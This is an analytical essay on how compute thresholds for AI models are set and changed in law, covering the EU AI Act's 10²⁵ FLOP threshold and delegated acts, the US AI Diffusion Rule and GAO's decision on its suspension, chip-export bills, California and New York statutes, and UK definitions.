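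In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission wrote that it could introduce additional thresholds as well as adjust the existing value. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows thresholds to take account of how many users a model may affect. A delegated act might therefore keep 10²⁵ for widely used models and set 10²⁶ for the rest.

Replacing training compute altogether would be legally riskier, since a court might rule that the choice of metric is an essential element of the law. It would also be technically difficult. *Beyond Training* points out that even the most detailed defense of the Act's compute thresholds covers only training and treats enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem.

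The Future of Life Institute's *Article 97* reproduces the Act's rules for delegated acts, which give the Parliament and the Council three months to review a new threshold. Either can extend the period to six months, and the two together can end it early.

Unlike some other EU laws, the AI Act has no urgency procedure for delegated acts. If a new training method made models of 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous, the Commission could not lower the threshold immediately and have Parliament and the Council review the change afterwards. It would have to persuade both to waive the rest of their objection period, or designate the models one by one.

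The Commission's power to amend the threshold runs for renewable five-year periods from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power by about November 2028, and either the European Parliament or the Council can stop the first renewal until about May 2029. If either did, the latest threshold would stay in force and only the legislature could change it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change any of this. Among other changes, it postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no amendments to Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the power to amend it. In Article 97, the Omnibus only added two delegated powers on other subjects, with their own five-year term.

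### The campaign for a higher threshold

By July 2025, France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital laws.

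Proposals to raise the threshold have tended to use 10²⁶. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to speed up a delegated act setting that number because the current threshold covers less capable models than the law was meant to cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation for the same increase and a periodic review.

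An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to the criteria for designating individual models, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. This ordering could cause a problem, because raising the threshold would remove many models from automatic coverage and make the Commission depend more on designation to catch any that were still dangerous.

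In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. Since then there has been no public sign of an act being proposed, adopted or rejected, and the Commission's online copy of the law still gave 10²⁵ in late November.

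If the Commission proposed 10²⁶, the Council would be unlikely to stop it. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, and with one more mid-sized country they would exceed 35 percent, enough to prevent an objection. Any successful objection would almost certainly have to come from the Parliament, where opponents need an absolute majority.

The Commission would still need a better reason to raise the threshold than France and Germany's. Article 51(3) lets it keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, but doesn't list relief for European companies as a reason to change it. As with the diesel factors, the Commission might be tempted to present a concession to industry as a technical adjustment. The technical case for an increase is much stronger here, but it doesn't necessarily justify the number industry wants.

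### How long an update would take

If frontier training compute keeps doubling about every six months, the rate given in *Hardware-Level Governance*, it will grow by about 41 percent during a three-month review and double during a six-month one.

| Doubling time | Growth in a three-month review | Growth in a six-month review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
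| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

The review is only the last large step. The law sets no schedule for the earlier steps, so all the lengths in this example except the review period are guesses. The last column uses the six-month doubling time.

| Step | Length | Months since the start | Size of the frontier, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical study | 6 months | 6 | 2 times |
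| Drafting and consulting national experts | 4 months | 10 | 3.2 times |
| Adoption and translation | 1 month | 11 | 3.6 times |
| Review by the Parliament and the Council | 3 months | 14 | 5 times |
| Publication and entry into force | 1 month | 15 | 5.7 times |

If either chamber extended the review, the process would take 18 months and the frontier would be eight times its original size. A study that began in January 2027 would lead to a new threshold in April 2028, or in July 2028 with an extension.

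Suppose the study concluded that the threshold should be a tenth of the largest training run. If the Commission proposed a number based on the largest run at the start of the study, the threshold would be only about 1/57 of the largest run when it took effect, or 1/80 after an extended review. At this rate, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ offsets about 20 months of growth, and most of those months would pass before the new threshold took effect.

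The Commission could allow for the delay by setting the threshold for the frontier it expects on the day the delegated act takes effect. An unexpected three-month extension would then make the threshold too low by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the typical error in Epoch AI's estimates based on test scores. The chambers' review is therefore a fairly small part of the problem. In this example, 11 of the 15 months pass before the Parliament and the Council receive anything to review.

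*Hardware-Level Governance* notes that the Act does not provide a formula for updating the threshold, but the Commission could also put one in the delegated act, for example one that doubled the threshold every six months. The chambers could then review the formula once instead of every new number. But if growth in training compute slowed, the threshold would soon exempt every existing model, and the Commission would need another delegated act to stop the increases.

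### Guidelines and the 10²³ indicator

Neither the European Parliament nor the Council could object to the 10²³ FLOP indicator in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The indicator helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, and so whether its developer has any of the duties for such models. The model must exceed that amount of compute and be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

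The Commission says 10²³ FLOP is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. With a billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP is therefore enough for about 17 trillion tokens:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³.

The compute indicator can misclassify models. Freshfields explains that a model above it is not general-purpose if it can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and that a smaller model may qualify if it is versatile enough.

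The guidelines also set a threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP on its changes without taking on those duties.

A delegated act that replaced the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would change the law. The guidelines only give the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret it. If a company challenged the Commission's treatment of a model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the Commission would have to show that the model met the Act's definition, and the indicator in its guidelines would not be enough. For a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act itself creates a presumption that the developer has to rebut.

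The difference is smaller in practice, because the Commission enforces these duties, has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, and can impose large fines. A small company whose model is just above 10²³ will probably comply instead of paying lawyers to find out whether a court would agree with the Commission.

The main argument for using guidelines is that they are much faster than delegated acts. The Commission opened its consultation on April 22, 2025, and published the final text on July 18. The process took 87 days, slightly less than the minimum review period for a delegated act if the chambers don't waive it. Companies, academics and civil society groups could all comment, and governments gave feedback through the European AI Board, where they coordinate their work on the Act. The guidelines gave developers some certainty two weeks before their duties began.

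The Commission also had no delegated power to turn the 10²³ indicator into law, because Article 97 does not cover the definition of a general-purpose model. Without guidelines, developers would have had to interpret "general-purpose" themselves until the courts or the legislature clarified it.

The argument against guidelines is that they can settle a law's scope without any elected chamber being able to stop them. The indicator rose from 10²² FLOP in the draft guidelines to 10²³ in the final text, according to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission could make this tenfold increase after a month of consultation. France and Germany's supporters want a tenfold increase in the systemic-risk threshold too, but moving it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would give both chambers at least three months to object.

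The stakes were lower because most duties at this level concern documentation and copyright. Guidance would be harder to defend if the Commission used it to change the practical effect of the 10²⁵ threshold. For example, developers often train models on text generated by other models. By deciding whether to count the operations used to generate that text, the Commission could move a model across the threshold without changing the number. The Parliament could protest or hold a hearing, but it could not object under Article 97.

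The chambers also have no control over much of the detail about what developers of models above the threshold must do. That detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which experts drafted and most leading Western developers have signed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies for formal standards on general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the code instead.

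### Decisions about single models

The Parliament and the Council cannot object when the Commission designates a particular model. This makes sense because a decision about one company should depend on evidence about its model, and the company can challenge the decision in court. The US House's vote on Jagdish Chadha's deportation showed the danger of letting legislators decide individual cases.

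The chambers have some control over the general criteria, because the Commission needs a delegated act to amend Annex XIII. They could object to a new criterion based on the number of users, for example, but not to the Commission applying that criterion to a particular model.

The Commission could raise the threshold in practice through individual decisions, without a delegated act. If it accepted every well-argued rebuttal from developers whose models fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the effective threshold would rise almost tenfold. Some of these exemptions may be desirable, since older or less efficient models have a stronger case as the most advanced models improve. But each developer would first have to notify the Commission and argue its case, and the AI Office would have to examine the evidence with limited staff.

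Individual decisions can also partly make up for the missing urgency procedure. Draft enforcement rules allowed the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, where there was an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Commission could therefore act quickly against one dangerous model, but not against a whole class of models just below the threshold.

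Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category that stands in for uncertainty about the models themselves. If so, individual decisions will strongly shape what the category means. The compute threshold is easier for legislators to control because it is a number they can see and argue about.

### Leaving the threshold alone

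The Parliament and the Council can object to a new threshold, but only if the Commission proposes one. The Commission's choice to keep the threshold at 10²⁵ has meant that the law covers a growing number of models that are no longer among the most advanced. At the assumed rate, the compute used to train frontier models grew more than sixfold between July 2025, when the Commission's plans were reported, and early December 2026, a little over 16 months later.

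Delaying a change to the threshold could be a good choice. The Commission may think that models above 10²⁵ FLOP deserve attention even if others are more capable, or that companies need a stable number while enforcement begins. It may also want to avoid a dispute, since raising the threshold could look like a concession to companies, and firmly enforcing the existing one could provoke Washington. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, raised the risk of provoking Washington in Bertuzzi's (2026) report on the start of enforcement, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* The Commission doesn't have to say which of these reasons, if any, explains the delay.

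The word "shall" in Article 51(3) suggests that the Commission has a duty to update the threshold, but "when necessary" lets it decide that no update is needed yet. The Parliament or a government could sue it for failing to act. The General Court ruled against the Commission for missing a deadline on endocrine disruptors, but that deadline was written into the law. Without such a deadline, anyone suing over the compute threshold would first have to convince the court that an update had become necessary.

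Under one of the new powers in the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must adopt delegated acts about overlapping product-safety rules by August 2, 2027. Legislators could have set a deadline for Article 51(3) in the same law, or changed the number themselves, but did neither. Both chambers may have been content with 10²⁵ in the summer of 2026, or they may have left it alone because they expected the Commission to deal with it separately, as it had said it preferred to do.

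The current threshold has one democratic advantage over any replacement set by delegated act, because both chambers voted for it as part of a law. A delegated threshold would take effect if neither chamber objected. But both chambers also voted for a definition based on the most advanced models, and the current threshold fits that definition less well the longer it stays unchanged.

The European Commission notes that it must consider every year whether to change the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI, such as those in employment and policing. It has no such yearly duty for the compute threshold. If it had to publish its reasons each year for keeping or changing the 10²⁵ threshold, members of the Parliament could challenge those reasons, although they still could not force it to propose a new number.

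## AI thresholds in US and UK law and proposals

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department set a compute threshold for AI models at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, but never enforced it. A new administration suspended the threshold by press release that May. A year later GAO, Congress's audit agency, decided that Congress could review part of the press release under the Congressional Review Act.

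### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before President Trump took office. The framework, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy the model and more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

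The rule required a license to export a model's weights if the developer had not published them and training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau would presume that it should refuse the license. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and the UK, could use an exception if they met security conditions. The exception did not cover exports to China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

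The bureau gave two reasons for choosing 10²⁶. First, controlling smaller models would achieve little, because companies already stored these models' weights all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models, at about 10²⁶, would make it significantly easier to threaten national security. Only the second reason concerns how dangerous a model is. The bureau acknowledged that models below the threshold had already "shown concerning capabilities", so a threshold based on danger alone might have been lower.

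The rule also exempted a closed model from licensing if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. This meant the effective threshold would rise as open models improved. The Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, would decide which open model was the best. If a developer had released an open model as capable as a typical closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, most closed models trained with between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have become exempt, without any change to the 10²⁶ threshold written in the rule.

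Exempting models worse than the best open model made sense, because a spy has no reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. But it also let a foreign company loosen American export controls by publishing a better model. Congress would have had no new number to vote on, and it is unclear whether the two agencies' finding about the best open model would have counted as a rule.

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Most countries outside the favored group could each import chips totaling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country's allowance was roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that gave security assurances could get up to twice as much.

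Companies had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025. The Republican majorities in Congress could have tried to cancel it before then with a joint resolution of disapproval, which Trump would presumably have signed. But enacting it would have barred the Commerce Department from issuing a substantially similar rule, and the department wanted to write a replacement.

### Suspension by press release

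Two days before the compliance date, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would issue a regulation formalizing the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. The head of the bureau had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

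The formal regulation was slow to appear. The department sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The 10²⁶ threshold therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agency rules, while the agency responsible for it acted as though it had been removed.

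Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If it was, the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

### GAO's decision

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12 as decision B-337935, treats the press release as two announcements. The planned rescission was not yet reviewable because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. The policy of not enforcing the rule was final, and GAO decided that this policy was itself a rule.

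GAO checked the press release against each element of the statutory definition. It was an agency statement because Congress had directed the Commerce Department to carry out the President's export-control powers, and the department was using its own authority under that law. It applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered. It concerned the future, since the department used it to tell companies how it would act from then on, and it changed policy.

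The department replied that the announcement wasn't final. It relied on a 2018 appeals court decision, *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, under which an agency action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO answered that this test determines when a private party can sue an agency, whereas the Congressional Review Act concerns congressional oversight.

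GAO still distinguishes final decisions from preliminary ones. In 2024 it found that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule, because the institute was asking for comments and planned to revise the text. The Commerce Department, by contrast, did not ask for comments on its enforcement policy or describe a later step at which it might reconsider.

The department also argued that it was only deciding how to use its enforcement staff. GAO had concluded that the Act did not cover several earlier enforcement policies because they were procedural rules that did not substantially affect outsiders. These included the Justice Department's 2018 policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally and the Education Department's policy of not penalizing borrowers for missing student loan payments during a 12-month period.

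GAO thought those policies were different because they left the underlying duties unchanged. Crossing the border illegally was already a crime, and borrowers still owed their payments, with interest. By contrast, the department's policy had in effect suspended every license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO compared this with a January 2026 case in which a credit union regulator had used a press statement to drop a reporting requirement. The department argued that its policy did not substantially affect outsiders, but GAO quoted the department's own claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

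The distinction is less clear than GAO's decision suggests. GAO itself said the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, so exporters' formal duties, like borrowers', had not changed. The difference is probably one of degree. The Education Department had announced an end date and told borrowers who could pay that they should, while the Commerce Department had told companies that the whole rule was a mistake and that it would not enforce any of it.

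GAO's approach is still better for delegated thresholds. Under the department's argument, an agency could remove a threshold in practice by announcing that nobody has to obey it, and Congress would have nothing to review until the agency completed the paperwork. The AI Diffusion Rule was in that position for 18 months.

### What Congress did with the decision

Warren had the decision printed in the *Congressional Record* on May 18 (Congressional Record, 2026). That started the review period, but no disapproval resolution appears to have come to a vote, and the deadline for introducing one passed over the summer.

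A resolution would have achieved little. Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it, and even if Congress had overridden the veto, cancelling the non-enforcement policy would not have forced officials to investigate anyone. The resolution's main use would have been to make senators vote publicly on the policy.

Warren had already used the Act against another export decision. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to any firm that those companies owned by at least 50 percent. Two months later it suspended the change for a year. The department published the suspension as a rule and submitted it to Congress. Warren and ten other senators could therefore introduce a disapproval resolution in March 2026 without first getting an opinion from GAO, whereas Congress had to wait a year to learn that it could act on the AI Diffusion Rule. Their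 resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026), reached the Senate's calendar of business.

In July, Warren used a different power, invoking a statute to demand information about enforcement of chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the rule was still in force and that violations carry a five-year limitation period. A later administration could in theory enforce the rule as written against someone who had exported weights in reliance on the press release.

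### The formal rescission

The rescission finally took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of a much larger rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly restricts foreign data centers that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips over the internet. It also requires licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks people may divert them, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

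The federal government thus removed a compute threshold for models and introduced a new threshold for computing capacity. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new control applies when a data center, or several linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s. If those chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed for a year, they would perform just under 10²⁵ operations:

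760 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴.

A Chinese company renting slightly less than the permitted maximum would therefore need about a year to train a model that reaches the EU's compute threshold, and more than ten years to reach the old American one. But capacity is a different measure from training compute. A company could rent less than the maximum from each of several unconnected data centers, or use the chips to run an existing model instead of training one.

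Because Congress received the rule so late in the session, the Democratic Congress that begins in January 2027 should get a second period to review it. A resolution of disapproval would cancel the whole rule, including the rescission, and so restore the 10²⁶ threshold to the regulations. It would also remove the new limits on Chinese companies' remote access, which many Democrats probably want to keep, and make it harder for a later administration to reintroduce them. Trump could veto the resolution, and his officials could again decline to enforce the old rule.

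Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Although the council is part of the White House, GAO's May decision makes it hard to argue that the department was merely passing on a presidential decision, which the Congressional Review Act does not cover, because the department adopted the rule using powers that Congress had told it to exercise.

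### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The Congressional Review Act generally doesn't cover a license for one company to sell advanced chips abroad. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would give Congress a separate check on such licenses.

The bill responds to a January 2026 change in policy on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licenses to sell the Nvidia H200 and equivalent chips to China, and the bureau now reviews applications case by case. Khawam (2026) reports in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that sales under the rule could reach nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

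The bill would sort chips by performance into two groups:

- "Covered" chips, such as the H200, meet a threshold for processing performance or memory bandwidth. The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing their export to China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries, or 60 days before during the summer recess. Congress could block the license by joint resolution.
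- "Restricted" chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell models, are above a higher threshold. The department would have to refuse a license, and the President could not waive the ban.

Companies often design products to fall just below a threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20, a chip it made for China. To prevent this, the bill would ban outright any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that met the processing threshold for covered chips, even if it was well below the threshold for restricted ones. A company could still get a license for an H200, but not for a new chip with the same processing performance.

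The bill would fix both thresholds for at least 24 months after the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. The Commerce Department could then change them, but only if it had the agreement of other agencies, had consulted Congress for 30 days, and had found that the change would not harm national security. Until the administration submitted the strategy, the department would have to refuse all new licenses for these exports. The bill would also cancel existing licenses.

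The committees would receive the notice but could not block a license by themselves, contrary to the impression some reports have given. Blocking a license would take a joint resolution, which the President could veto. A binding committee veto would be even harder to reconcile with *Chadha* than a one-house veto.

The confusion may come from arms sales, which the bill takes as its model. The State Department tells congressional committees about a planned sale before it gives formal notice, and if a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold" on it, the department generally waits. This practice is voluntary, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold and gave formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The AI OVERWATCH Act does not provide for holds, and Khawam doubts that the practice would develop under an administration that opposes the bill.

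Without holds, the formal veto would be weak. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales over the past 50 years, and none has blocked a sale. But having to notify Congress makes sales public and gives the executive a reason to drop ones that would cause trouble. For chip sales, the notification requirement might matter more than Congress's power to vote against them.

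The committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. A similar split in the whole House would easily exceed the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but members of a foreign affairs committee may be more worried about China than their colleagues.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, agreed with a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. He thought export bans would help Chinese chipmakers grow, and preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also opposed the bill. The constitutional objection is fairly weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and the President's powers over these exports come from statutes.

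Khawam argues that an outright ban written for today's chips and today's view of China could outlast the reasons for it through inertia, whereas a requirement to notify Congress can adapt. Others think notification is too lenient, because a determined president could approve sales that most members opposed.

By March 2026 the bill had not gone beyond the House committee, although Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks had announced plans for a Senate version. The House bill appears not to have received a floor vote since. Unless Congress enacts it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

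### State laws that keep the threshold in the statute

California and New York have written compute thresholds into their AI laws and left the power to change them with their legislatures. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

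Officials advise on these definitions but cannot change them. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report to the legislature every year on whether to update them. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover it, and how easily outsiders could check this. The 10²⁶ threshold remains unless the legislature passes a new statute.

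Under SB 1047, a vetoed bill, a state agency could have reset the compute threshold by itself. A cautious alternative is to let officials only recommend changes, which makes a legislative veto unnecessary. The threshold also has the full authority of a statute, and lawmakers receive public advice from people who have studied the evidence.

Requiring legislation delays updates to the threshold. If the department recommended a new number on January 1, 2027, and the legislature passed it that September, it would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. Frontier training runs would have grown fourfold over that year if they kept doubling every six months. A bill can take effect sooner as an urgency measure, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

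New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers' duties under the amended act begin in 2027. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and gives the state power to make rules to implement it.

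A power to make rules for carrying out a statute does not normally include changing a number in it, so raising 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ would probably take another act. But the office could still affect who is covered. For example, it might have to decide how to count operations when a developer builds on somebody else's model. Its choice of method could move a model across the threshold, much as Commission guidelines can in the EU.

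| Law or bill | Main threshold | Who can change it | Legislature's role in a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | Can disapprove by joint resolution |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (bill) | Chip performance | Commerce Department, after at least 24 months | Consulted for 30 days; can probably also disapprove the new rule |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | State agency for compute; legislature for cost | Must pass a statute to change the cost threshold |
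| SB 53, California | 10²⁶ operations | Legislature, on officials' advice | Must pass a statute |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10²⁶ operations | Legislature | Must pass a statute |

The Department of Technology's first report is due within weeks. If the legislature ignores several of these reports in a row, California's threshold could become as outdated as one no official had ever reviewed, though it would be clear who was responsible.

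### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason magazine reported in November. Congress has not passed it.

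Because the bill itself lists the precursor traits, Congress would make the main choice about what to ban. That is appropriate for a prohibition, which has much heavier consequences than a duty to publish documents. But traits are harder to apply than a threshold number of operations. A developer may have to build and test a model to learn whether it has a prohibited ability. Someone, most obviously the new department, would have to decide which tests to use and what score was too high.

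If the department set such scores for all developers, they would be delegated thresholds, and the Congressional Review Act would apply to them unless the new law provided otherwise. Congress would therefore have a check on them even if the bill did not include one. That check would be weak while the President supported the department, and it would not cover a decision that a particular company's model had a prohibited trait.

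The Commerce Department's November rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever it would previously have used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced one term with the other. The H100s in an ordinary data center are now "advanced SI semiconductors" in federal regulations. A law against superintelligence would therefore need its own definition of the term. Without one, lawyers could argue that the law banned every chatbot or, just as plausibly, that it banned nothing in particular.

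### Presidential orders and the June 2026 framework

Congress has no fast procedure for cancelling an AI threshold that the President sets personally. The Congressional Review Act covers only rules from federal agencies and takes its definition of an agency from the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an agency under that statute, because Congress had not clearly said that its requirements applied to the President.

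President Joe Biden set the first federal compute threshold by executive order in October 2023. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The Commerce Department could replace these figures with its own. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress could have overridden either president with an ordinary law, but it was not guaranteed a vote on creating or removing the threshold.

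In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Congress cannot use the Congressional Review Act to disapprove it.

Documents that agencies write under the framework could count as rules. For example, if an agency issued general criteria for all developers on which models are advanced enough to test, GAO might well find that the criteria were a rule, even though participation was voluntary. In its May decision, GAO noted that it had treated Federal Reserve letters to banks as rules because they affected how the banks operated. A company that depends on federal contracts or export licenses may feel similar pressure to follow voluntary criteria.

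The argument would be weaker if an agency negotiated separately with each company. The Act is also little help when an agency acts against a single developer. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare concluded that the arrangements amounted to a licensing system.

Members of Congress also have to know that criteria exist before they can ask GAO about them. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Congress can hold hearings, demand documents or pass a law setting its own testing threshold. The Democratic majority will be able to do the first two without Trump's agreement.

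### AI definitions in the UK

The UK has no compute threshold for AI, but ministers have defined AI for screening company takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must get the government's approval before acquiring more than 25 percent of certain companies in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, one of which is AI. A deal that goes ahead without approval is void. The companies covered are described in regulations rather than in the Act itself.

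Those regulations define AI by its function, as technology that allows a device or software to perceive its surroundings through data, interpret the data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions toward a specific objective. This definition alone would cover a very large number of companies, so the regulations apply only to those that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.

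The government first proposed a much broader definition. It narrowed the definition to the three uses after companies and investors objected during a consultation, then laid the regulations before Parliament. Both Houses had to approve the regulations, and did so in 2021. As with most affirmative instruments, the public had more influence on the definition during consultation than members of Parliament had when they voted.

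A definition based on use does not go out of date just because training runs get bigger, but it can miss the models that worry people most. If a company trained a chatbot with 10²⁷ operations but did not develop it for any of the three listed uses, a buyer of the company might not have to notify the government under the AI heading. Ministers can still examine deals outside the compulsory list. The definition would cover a much smaller firm that made software for recognizing faces in shops.

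In July 2025 the government consulted on changes to the sensitive areas, including the AI definition. Both Houses would have to approve any new definition.

The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but had published no bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 and again in 2025 that would have created an AI authority. It took its basic definition of AI from the takeover regulations but left out their three-use limit, so it would have covered far more companies than they do.

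If the government introduces a bill, it will have to decide who defines "most powerful". Parliament could put a number in the Act, as California did, or let a minister set one by statutory instrument. Under the affirmative procedure, a minister whose party controlled the Commons could probably change the number within months.

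## Democratic legitimacy and the charge of politicization

The case for letting elected chambers reject a delegated threshold, whether it concerns mercury or AI models, comes down to three claims:

1. Setting a threshold involves a value choice as well as a judgment about facts.
2. A value choice that binds everyone needs democratic authorization.
3. A standing power to reject the threshold provides that authorization.

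If all three premises are true, a threshold that is not vetoed during its review period is democratically legitimate, even if no legislator voted on it. Anyone who thinks vetoes only politicize technical judgments must reject at least one of them.

### How the costs of error set the cut-off

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. *Inductive Risk* quotes Rudner as saying that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Wavell quotes two of his examples. People should be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

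Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that it also arises earlier, while scientists are producing the evidence. In the dioxin research she discussed, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones contained tumors. Counting the doubtful cases as tumors makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, and leaving those cases out makes regulators more likely to allow a harmful one. Someone testing whether an AI model can help build a biological weapon faces a similar choice about ambiguous results.

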